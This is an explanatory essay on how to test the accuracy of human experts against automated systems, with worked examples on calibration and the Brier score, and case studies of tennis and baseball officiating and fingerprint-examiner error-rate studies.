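# Validating Expert Judgement and Deciding When People Should Rely on Automated Systems

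## What it means to validate an expert's judgement

Many organisations now put the same decision to a human expert and to an automated decision system, which is software that makes or recommends a decision. These systems range from simple point scores to large language models. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that a program also analyses, and a loan officer reviews an application alongside a computed risk score. When the expert and the system disagree, the expert commonly has the final say. The expert may override the system by deciding against its recommendation, or defer to it by following the recommendation even when they disagree with it.

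Whether this gets more cases right than the machine would alone depends on how good the expert's judgement is, which organisations often haven't checked. Validating an expert's judgement means using evidence, rather than credentials or confidence, to check that their judgements are accurate enough for their use. Some research on expertise skips this check and studies people whom colleagues nominate as experts. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, instead require superior performance that the person can reproduce. They give the example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently and eloquently about the stars while making predictions that bear no relation to events. They require reproducibility because luck affects almost every outcome, so a short run of good calls is weak evidence of ability.

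### Specifying, testing and monitoring

To test an expert's judgement, a tester must first specify what the expert is deciding, what information the expert can use, and how to score the answer. For example, if a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit suspects that an infant has an infection, the tester must specify whether the judgement is "this infant is infected" or "this infant needs treatment now", whether the nurse sees the chart or only the infant, and whether a missed infection counts the same as a false alarm.

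Skilled people often can't supply all of this themselves. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for work on its successes, give an example in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Some neonatal nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers drew out the cues by taking the nurses through specific incidents in semi-structured interviews. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

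Those interviews were good specification, but interviews about remembered incidents do not show how often a nurse raises the alarm over a healthy infant. To find that out, a tester has to collect cases, record the nurse's judgement before anyone knows the answer, and count the false alarms. Monitoring means continuing to count afterwards, which is necessary because patients change and skills fade. Kahneman and Klein ask for continuous monitoring of any algorithm that replaces human judgement, partly because a changing environment can make it obsolete. The same reason seems to apply to a person's judgement.

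The specification also has to be narrow. Professionals are commonly skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable and much less well with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. A professional's good result on one task is therefore poor evidence of how well they do a related one.

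### The basic measures

Ground truth is the answer a tester treats as correct when scoring a judgement. It might be a measurement, a later event or the verdict of a panel, and it can be wrong. Suppose a laboratory test serves as ground truth for 100 infants and gets 5 of them wrong. A nurse who judges all 100 correctly will score 95, while a nurse who makes the same five mistakes as the test, and no others, will score 100.

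The standard measures for yes-or-no judgements are sensitivity, the share of actual positives that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of actual negatives that the judge clears. Suppose a nurse assesses 200 infants, 20 of whom are infected, and flags 16 of the infected infants and 18 of the 180 healthy ones. The nurse's sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and specificity is 162/180, or 90%.

The percentage of correct answers can be very misleading here. The nurse is right about 178 of 200 infants, or 89%. A colleague who never flagged anyone would be right about 180, or 90%, but would miss every infection. The chance that a flagged infant is infected also depends on how common the condition is. In this group, 16 of the 34 flagged infants are infected. If the same 20 infections occurred among 2,000 infants, a nurse with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 214, and still only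 16 of them would be infected.

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or within one person. Suppose a nurse reviews 50 infants' charts twice, some weeks apart and without recognising them, and changes the verdict on 10. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those 10 charts must be wrong, so the tester knows that at least 10 of the 100 verdicts are wrong without knowing the correct verdict for any infant. Noise audits apply the same logic to several people judging the same files.

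Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a statistical model that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He then compared the clinicians with their models on new cases and found that the models were almost always more accurate. Since each model was based only on its clinician's own judgements, Kahneman and Klein see noise as the only plausible explanation, meaning that the clinicians applied their own policies too inconsistently.

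Judgements stated as probabilities need different measures. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated nurse gives each of 50 infants an 80% chance of infection, about 40 of them should be infected. People tend to be overconfident. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

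Discrimination is the ability to tell apart cases with different outcomes. One way to measure it is to pair every infected infant with every healthy one and count how often the infected infant received the higher probability of infection. Suppose a nurse gives two infected infants 70% and 40%, and two healthy ones 50% and 10%. The nurse orders three of the four possible pairs correctly (all but 40% against 50%), for a score of 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Statisticians usually report this figure as the area under the curve, or AUC.

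A person can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. On a ward where 10% of infants have an infection, a nurse who says "10%" about every infant is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone choose whom to treat. A nurse who says 90% for every infected infant and 80% for every healthy one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The second nurse is more useful, because anyone with a record of past cases can use it to correct the estimates. The first nurse's estimates can't be corrected this way, because they are the same for infected and healthy infants.

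### The Brier score

A single number that reflects both qualities comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried that forecasters were gaming the schemes that graded them, forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives them no reason to. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

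B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Monday, and it rains. That forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. On Tuesday the forecaster says 70%, and it stays dry, for (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is 0.25, exactly what somebody would get by saying 50% on both days. One confident miss has wiped out the credit for a very good call. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it gives 0.50 here and runs from 0 to 2, where the modern version runs from 0 to 1. The two are easy to confuse when comparing published scores.)

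A little algebra shows why the score protects against gaming. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by announcing what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they round up to certainty.

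A raw score means little without something to compare it with. Brier gave ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his original scale. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time. The lower score is evidence of skill, although ten forecasts are very few. A longer series of 85 forecasts in the same paper was poorly calibrated, because it rained only about half the time when forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more.

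An example with ten days, five of them wet, shows how the score combines calibration and discrimination. One forecaster says 80% on five days, four of which are wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which is wet. This forecaster scores 0.16. A second forecaster, who says 50% every day, scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference of 0.09 comes entirely from discrimination. A third forecaster sorts the days into the same two groups as the first but says 100% and 0%, and scores 0.20. The extra 0.04 compared with the first forecaster comes from overconfidence.

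### When intuition deserves trust

Testing an expert's judgement takes time and cases, so it would help to know beforehand where skill is likely. Kahneman and Klein worked on this question together, having expected to disagree. They start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, whether or not anyone can name them. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

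Burning buildings probably give early signs that they are about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock's price already reflects whatever public information could have predicted it, so a trader's years of experience give little reason to trust a hunch about one share. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but the better bets pay off over time, and players improve at finding them with practice.

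Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

It can be hard to tell which kind of environment one is in. Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political forecasting hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's long study in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The finding supports distrust of those specialists, but it does not prove that the task is impossible, since they may have missed cues that were there.

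Good conditions also don't guarantee that a particular person is skilled. Kahneman and Klein note that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn but still gave too much weight to a player's looks. The two conditions are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for skill and how sceptical to be at the start, but they can't replace a test of the individual.

An expert's own confidence is also a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuitions from long practice and intuitions from mental shortcuts both come to mind unbidden as a single answer, and the expert can't tell them apart by how they feel. People often feel confident because the information is consistent, regardless of its quality, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make them very sure. Kahneman experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer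 training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt, with each new candidate, that he could see how the person would turn out.

In Klein's somewhat different experience, the weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he had studied typically declined to judge matters outside their competence. The paper links this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Confidence may be more informative in such jobs, but an organisation would need the calibration figures to know.

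### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have been comparing experts with statistical formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists. The formulas predicted better in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest of the later reviews discussed here. It covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein summarise the counts as 63 studies in which formulas did better, 8 in which people did better, and 65 with no real difference. This is stronger evidence that formulas are rarely worse than people than that they are always better. The formulas were often wrong as well, and much of their advantage came from giving a weak cue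 the same weight every time, which people do not do. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to win clearly where cues are weak, and also in highly predictable work such as running an airport's automatic trains, where a person's occasional lapse of attention is the main source of error.

Researchers in Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, study experienced people in the field and have several replies to the sceptics. They argue that building a formula requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and stable conditions. A fire commander deciding whether to pull a crew out has few of these. They also argue that the sceptics' evidence of human error is weaker than it looks. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Expert Intuition Is Not Rational Choice*, gives the example of the "hot hand", the belief of coaches and players that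 an athlete can be on a streak. Researchers long taught that this belief was a fallacy, until others traced that conclusion to a statistical mistake. Klein, Shneiderman and colleagues (2017), in *Why Expertise Matters*, go further and argue that the challenges to expertise from five research communities, including computer science, are misguided.

These replies are good arguments against always preferring formulas, but weaker arguments for trusting an untested expert. Gigerenzer reports finding little evidence that inconsistency, in the sense of breaking logical rules across a set of choices, harms people in the real world. Goldberg's result concerns a different kind of inconsistency. His clinicians failed to apply their own policy steadily from case to case, and that made them less accurate.

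The two schools also judge experts against different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by the judgement of their peers and compare them with less accomplished colleagues. Meehl's successors compare experts with the best available formula. As Kahneman and Klein point out, an experienced clinician can outperform a novice and still do worse than a linear model. Someone deciding whether to let an expert overrule a machine needs to know how the expert compares with the machine.

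### The arithmetic of disagreement

Even that comparison is not enough if it covers only overall accuracy. Suppose a machine and an expert each answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases. The machine is right in 900 and the expert in 850, and they disagree in 150.

When the expert and the machine give the same yes-or-no answer, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases add equally to their totals of correct answers. The machine's lead of 50 must therefore come from the 150 cases where they disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so the machine is right in 100 and the expert in 50. The expert is right in 85% of all cases but in only a third of the disagreements, so always following the expert gives 50 fewer correct answers than always following the machine.

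The same two accuracy figures are compatible with very different amounts of disagreement, and the value of the expert changes accordingly:

| Cases in which they disagree | Machine right | Expert right | Correct answers if someone always picked the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| 250 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the expert makes every error the machine makes, and so adds nothing. In the bottom row, the expert and the machine never make the same error.

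An organisation may be able to tell in advance whether the expert or the machine is right in some disagreements, though not in all. Suppose that 40 of the 150 disagreements share a feature that staff can recognise beforehand, and that the expert is right in 30 of those 40. Following the expert in those cases and the machine everywhere else gains 30 correct answers and loses 10, for a total of 920. This is called complementarity, which means that the human and machine together do better than either alone. The expert is still the weaker judge overall, and is right in only 20 of the other 110 disagreements. If all errors are equally serious, following the expert in a chosen group of disagreements increases the number of correct answers only if the expert is right in more than half of them.

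An expert might have private information, meaning facts or cues that are missing from the system's inputs. For example, a doctor may see how a patient looks when the system has only the patient's chart. A formal test can examine whether an expert has such information.

The hard part is identifying in advance the cases in which the expert does well. Anyone who searches 150 past disagreements for such a group will find one by luck, so the count of 30 right out of 40 has to come from new cases. The sample also has to be large enough. With 30 right out of 40, a 95% confidence interval for the expert's true rate runs from about 60% to 86%, well above half. With 8 right out of 10, the observed rate is higher, but the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the expert might be no better than chance.

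A sound rule can still fail in use. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. An expert with this bias accepts the machine's answer even in the 40 cases, and the total falls back from 920 to 900. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate, often after seeing it make a mistake. An expert who overrides the machine at every disagreement brings the total down to 850. The organisation can't tell which of these is happening from the final decisions alone, so it has to record the expert's judgement before the machine's answer appears.

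## Tennis and baseball officials: people corrected by a machine

A tennis line judge decides whether a ball landed in or out. A baseball umpire decides whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible target above home plate. Cameras now measure both within seconds, so researchers can score every call, including the ones nobody disputed, which they can do for few other experts.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) contrasts tennis umpiring with a judge's decision about whether to release a defendant before trial. People disagree about how to weigh the risks of release against the harms of detention, so it is unclear what counts as a mistake. The judge may also know things that aren't in the file. Nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. This last problem, where an earlier decision determines which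 outcomes can be observed, is called selective labels. A tennis umpire has almost no private information about where a ball landed, and the cameras record the bounce whatever the umpire calls.

### What the cameras measure

Both sports use Hawk-Eye, which films the ball from several fixed cameras. Each image gives a line from its camera to the ball, and the lines cross at the ball's position. Software repeats this for each frame to trace the ball's path, then calculates where the ball hit the court or crossed the plate.

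Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm in tennis, where the ball is 67 mm wide, though individual errors can be larger. For baseball, the league's own guide, *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*, gives a margin of about a sixth of an inch, or 4 mm. The International Tennis Federation (ITF, 2020) notes that a ball slides or rolls along the ground as it bounces, which makes its first point of contact hard to identify. The federation therefore tests tracking systems before officials may rely on them. It tests each system in a laboratory, then at a tournament where officials don't use the system's calls, and only then allows a live trial.

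In baseball, cameras can locate a pitch to within millimetres, but each league faced the harder problem of deciding which locations count as strikes. The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional space between the batter's knees and mid-torso, but it also makes the umpire's judgement final. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) shows that the zone in practice was always a mixture of the written rule and what umpires enforced. Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years on trials, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that officials lowered the automated zone after players found it taller than they expected. MLB settled on a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. South Korea's league puts the top at 55.75%, which is about 4 cm higher for a batter 1.83 m tall.

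The leagues also had to decide how to handle measurement error. According to *Automated Balls and Strikes*, an account by the outside group UmpScorecards of how it grades umpires, MLB's challenges appear to allow no margin for it. The system has overturned calls by less than a tenth of an inch, which is smaller than its stated margin of error. In those cases the umpire may have been right, but the rules make the machine's call final.

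### Tennis umpires before and after review

Hawk-Eye cameras were recording professional tennis before players could use them to challenge calls. In March 2006, tournaments began letting players do so, with a stadium screen showing everyone where the ball had landed. Players had two or three challenges a set and lost one only when they were wrong. Almog and colleagues could therefore use the same camera system to check umpires' calls with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches at seven tournaments without review and 589 matches at 28 tournaments with it, all between 2005 and 2008.

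The tracking data did not include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them. If a player's shot bounced out but that player won the point, an official must have called it in. If a first serve landed in but a second serve followed, an official must have called it out. Challenge records showed which calls had changed on review, and the researchers checked their method against video of 43 matches. Their raw figures for balls landing within 100 mm of a line are:

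| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Out balls first called in | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| In balls first called out | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| All initial mistakes | 13.89 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes remaining after challenges | 13.89 | 9.02 |

Some people had worried that umpires would take less care once a machine could catch their mistakes. The total gives no sign of that. After adjusting for the ball's distance and speed, the score and the type of match, Almog and colleagues put the fall in initial mistakes at 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so there may have been no real change. (Accounts of an earlier version, titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, describe an overall reduction in errors. The November 2026 revision is more cautious.)

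The mix of mistakes changed more clearly. Without review, umpires wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out. With review, the adjusted rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. If "in" is the positive answer, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. For serves within 20 mm of the line, which are among the hardest calls in the sport, the rate of initial mistakes rose by 7.3 points.

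This evidence is fairly good but not decisive. The difference between the changes on the two sides of the line was 14.5 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But tournaments did not adopt review at random, and only seven supplied the "before" data. Among events observed both with and without review, the difference was 10.2 points and not statistically significant.

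### Why umpires preferred one mistake to the other

Almog and colleagues explain the shift by what happens after a reversal. If an umpire calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger wins the point and no further ruling is needed. If the umpire calls a ball out and it was in, the call has already stopped play. The chair umpire, who oversees the match, must then judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. A player who has just seen the officials get one call wrong may dispute this second ruling. Being overruled on an "out" call therefore causes the officials more trouble, and they can avoid it by calling doubtful balls in.

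Umpires' behaviour within matches fits this account. After Hawk-Eye publicly reversed a call, their later close calls shifted away from that kind of mistake. Each reversed "out" call shifted them 8.9 points more than each reversed "in" call. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

Umpires might instead have been learning from Hawk-Eye. Without review, they called "in" only about 43% of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, and research on vision suggests that people tend to misplace the bounce of a moving ball. If umpires had been calling too many balls out, Hawk-Eye would have shown them the error. The study can't distinguish learning from a wish to avoid awkward reversals. It does make it less likely that umpires simply wanted to be overruled less often. Challenges reversed 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken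 "out" calls, so an umpire with that aim had reason to call more balls out.

The shift matters to anyone deciding whether to buy a review system. Applying the observed correction rates to the umpires' old mistakes predicts 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100 close calls, but the actual figure was 9.0, so the forecast was too pessimistic. If wrongly calling a ball in did more than about four times as much harm as wrongly calling one out, however, the same forecast would have been too optimistic, because umpires had started wrongly calling more balls in.

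### Baseball's challenge system

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. In 2026 MLB began letting players challenge these calls. Under the rules MLB (2025) announced, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, immediately and without help. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning. The review takes about 15 seconds, and the scoreboard shows the result.

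Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 a game, and overturned 54% of the calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49% and pitchers 40%.

Players choose which calls to challenge, so none of these figures is an umpire's error rate. Early in the season they challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The overturn rate also depends on tactics. Players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, when a team often has no reason to save one. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, calculate when a challenge is worth the risk of losing it, and conclude that the overturn rate alone can be a misleading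 measure even of how well players use the system.

The overturn rate is just as misleading for comparing umpires. Players overturned 66% of the challenged calls of one umpire, Andy Fletcher, and 42% of those of another, Jansen Visconti. Suppose one umpire makes four mistakes in a game, all obvious, and players challenge only those, for an overturn rate of 100%. A second umpire makes twenty mistakes, all on very close pitches, and players challenge eight calls and win four, for a rate of 50%. The second umpire is much worse despite the lower rate. A fair comparison has to score every call, which the cameras make possible.

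In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They separated where umpires placed the edge of the zone from how sharply they switched from "ball" to "strike" around it. In 2026 umpires moved the edge inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the earlier trend predicted, while the sharpness continued its earlier trend. For standard fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in the previous eleven seasons. They called balls on about 15% of pitches inside it, the same as before. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of balls called on pitches inside the zone rose from 13% to 18%.

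As in tennis, officials mainly changed which call they favored when in doubt. The cause is harder to isolate in baseball because MLB introduced the new zone and the challenges together, and umpires had not been trying to apply that zone before.

Lee and colleagues also found that after losing a challenge, umpires tended to adjust their calls at the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game, most clearly when they had been calling it too tightly. By the start of their next game the adjustment was no longer detectable, although the data could not rule out a small one. A public correction may be a weak form of training, but umpires certainly notice it. *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a March 2026 game in which a batter overturned two strike-three calls in a row, and the crowd cheered that more loudly than the home runs.

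MLB had also tried full automation in the minor leagues, with the system sending every call to the umpire through an earpiece. South Korea's league has worked this way since 2024 and allows no challenges, according to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026). In a 2024 MLB survey that Wang and colleagues report, only 8% of players and coaches favoured full automation, while 54% preferred challenges. Among fans, the figures were 23% and 47%. Full automation would have been more accurate, but the league's commissioner called the players' preference a key factor in the decision to use challenges.

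### Wimbledon with the system switched off

Fortune (2024) reported that Wimbledon would replace its line judges with electronic calls on all match courts from 2025. The tournament also dropped player challenges. Each court kept a chair umpire and a review official, who watches the tracking and camera feeds and can advise the umpire.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when Kartal hit a shot well past the baseline. The system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and an automated voice said "stop". The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, telephoned for advice while television replays showed that the ball was out. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

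According to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025), the organisers said that operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court for one game, and that the system had missed three calls. Helwerth had made the first two himself without knowing that the tracking was off.

Helwerth was allowed to make the third call too. Under the rule described in Newswav's *Wimbledon umpire at centre of line-call controversy has ‘rest day’ on Monday*, the chair umpire makes the call when the system can't, and orders a replay only if unable to tell where the ball landed. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he had the authority and the knowledge to give her the point. The club nonetheless said he had followed the established process.

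Helwerth had no warning that the system had stopped working and no video replay to consult. A working system is silent when the ball is in, so he could not tell from the silence that it had failed. To call the ball out, he would have had to trust his own eyes over a machine that the tournament had just installed because it was better than human eyes. Rothenberg's *Calling Out for Humanity in Tennis* quotes Pavlyuchenkova as saying, "He probably was scared to take such a big decision."

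Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off tracking by hand. That prevents a repeat of this error, but it doesn't help an umpire recognise other failures. For 2026 the tournament added video review on six courts. *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists examples of umpires' judgement calls that can be reviewed, such as whether a ball bounced twice or a player touched the net, but no line calls.

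### Measuring, correcting or replacing the official

An organisation can measure its officials' decisions without correcting them during the game, and so learn how good each official is. Baseball did this for years before 2026. Lee and colleagues cite research which found that umpires' perception became more precise over the seasons but some of their biases persisted, so measurement may help but may not be enough.

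Allowing challenges to officials' calls corrects some mistakes and keeps officials in practice. In tennis, however, challenges correct only about 28% of initial mistakes near the line. They also change how officials decide, so an organisation has to measure officials' performance again after introducing challenges.

If the machine makes every call, nearly all mistakes larger than its own measurement error disappear. This is the most accurate arrangement for line calls, because the official can add almost nothing while the system works. But the organisation no longer records what the official would have called, so it stops measuring the official's judgement just when that judgement becomes the backup. The official may also lose skill from having less practice. A tournament that relies on the chair umpire when the system fails could have umpires call some matches without hearing the system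 and score their calls afterwards. It would also need to tell umpires at once when tracking stops.

Much of this depends on conditions that are rare outside sport. The cameras are accurate enough for officials to treat as ground truth, so an umpire who disagrees with them is almost always wrong. In medicine, a doctor may disagree with an algorithm because of information missing from its input. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best where the reviewing system is similarly accurate, since people can reasonably dispute a less reliable one.

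In sport, every call can also be checked within seconds against a fixed definition. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may wait years to learn whether a scan showed an early cancer. A baseball umpire's mistake can be reversed before the next pitch. A mistake in tennis sometimes can't be fully reversed, because an interrupted rally can't be restarted from where it stopped, and a surgeon can't undo the removal of a healthy organ.

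## Fingerprint examiners: tests with known answers

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a print from a crime scene came from a particular person's finger. In real cases, there is usually no independent way to check the examiner's answer. A conviction doesn't confirm it, because the jury may have relied on the examiner's testimony. Researchers therefore test examiners on prints collected from volunteers. Because the researchers know whose finger made each print, they can mark each answer right or wrong.

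### From a database search to a conclusion

A latent print is one that someone left unintentionally. It is often small or smudged, and it may overlap another print. Examiners compare it with an exemplar, a print from a known person that is usually much clearer.

If police have no suspect, an examiner can run the latent through an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which searches a database and lists the most similar exemplars, closest first. The examiner then makes the decision. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the steps. The examiner first studies the latent and decides whether it has enough detail to compare. If it does, the examiner compares it with an exemplar and reports an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result. The professional guidelines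 the paper cites require a second examiner to verify every identification, but verification is optional for the other two results.

No measurement determines how much similarity is enough to declare a match. A 2016 review by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) noted that some examiners look for a set number of matching features, such as eight or twelve, while others use no fixed number. Some examiners exclude a print over a single difference that distortion can't explain.

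### Credentials, proficiency tests and black-box studies

Certification is a credential for individual examiners. A proficiency test is an exercise with known answers, which laboratories must take periodically to keep their accreditation. Examiners normally know when they are being tested. In a blind test, the laboratory's managers disguise the exercise as an ordinary case, so the examiner handles it like any other.

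A black-box study gives many examiners pairs of prints of known origin and scores only their answers, not how they reached them. It resembles the test sets that mammogram readers use. It can estimate error rates across many laboratories, but it can't show how well one laboratory stores evidence or searches a database. A blind test can show this because the fake case passes through the whole laboratory.

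### Two large studies

Ulery and colleagues ran the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners. They recruited 169 practising examiners and gave each about 100 fingerprint pairs from a pool of 744, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They searched the FBI's database of 58 million people for similar prints to make the non-matching pairs difficult.

Examiners made 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers in which they considered the latent good enough for an identification. They made 6 false identifications, a rate of 0.1%. When comparing prints from the same finger, they wrongly excluded a match 450 times, or in 7.5% of comparisons. Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% made at least one wrong exclusion. Of the participants, 65% said they were unaware of ever having made a wrong exclusion since their training.

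That gap is understandable, because examiners work in a culture where a false identification is considered the worse mistake, and many laboratories don't routinely recheck exclusions. An examiner who wrongly excludes the right person may therefore never find out, and has little chance to learn from the error.

Certified examiners reached definite conclusions more often than uncertified ones, which is an advantage because there was no significant difference in accuracy. But a court can't infer from a certificate that its holder makes fewer mistakes. Years of experience showed no significant relationship with accuracy either.

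The successor study used the FBI's newer and larger database, Next Generation Identification, which is better at finding similar prints. This might make the examiner's job harder, because the wrong candidates look more like the right one. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners and found no evidence that false identifications had increased.

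Each examiner received 80 non-matching pairs and 20 matching ones, without knowing the proportion. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs and 2,830 to matching pairs. Examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of the responses to non-matching pairs and wrong exclusions in 4.2% of the responses to matching pairs. The 4.2% is a share of all responses to matching pairs, including those where examiners set the latent aside as having no value, so the comparable figure from 2011 is 5.3% rather than 7.5%.

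One person can change these rates a great deal. *Episode 282* (2025), a podcast discussion of the study, reports 23 false identifications, 13 of them by a single participant. Without that participant, the rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.09%. An average for the profession is therefore a poor guide to any particular examiner, and 80 non-matching pairs are too few to measure such a rare error in one person.

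As with the nurse's alarms over infected infants, the share of identifications that are wrong depends on how many pairs match. In the successor study, where a fifth of the pairs matched, 23 of about 1,790 identifications were wrong, or 1.3%. If only 1 pair in 100 had matched and the examiners had performed as before, nearly a quarter of their identifications would have been wrong. In practice, a second examiner should catch some of these errors, and many non-matching pairs may be easier to reject than those in the study. Still, the chance that an identification is right depends on how the candidate print was found as well as on the examiner's skill.

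### What to do with inconclusive answers

Examiners gave many inconclusive answers in both studies, and the error rate depends on how a researcher counts them. In the 2011 study, examiners compared prints from different fingers 4,083 times and called 455 of those comparisons inconclusive. PCAST leaves these out and divides the 6 false identifications by the remaining 3,628, for a rate of 0.17%. Including them lowers the rate to 0.15%.

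The difference is larger in a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, which PCAST also reviewed. Examiners there made 42 false identifications. The rate is 4.2% among the 995 definite conclusions and 3.0% with 403 inconclusive answers added. (As many as 35 of the errors may have been clerical. PCAST declined to remove them, since researchers shouldn't discard errors after seeing the results.)

A researcher could also count an inconclusive answer as an error, on the ground that the prints did have a true origin and the examiner failed to find it. Applying each approach to the successor study, after removing latents that examiners considered to have no value, gives very different results:

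| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, different fingers | Error rate, same finger |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 0.24% | 5.0% |
| Leave out | 0.29% | 6.3% |
| Count as errors | 16% | 26% |

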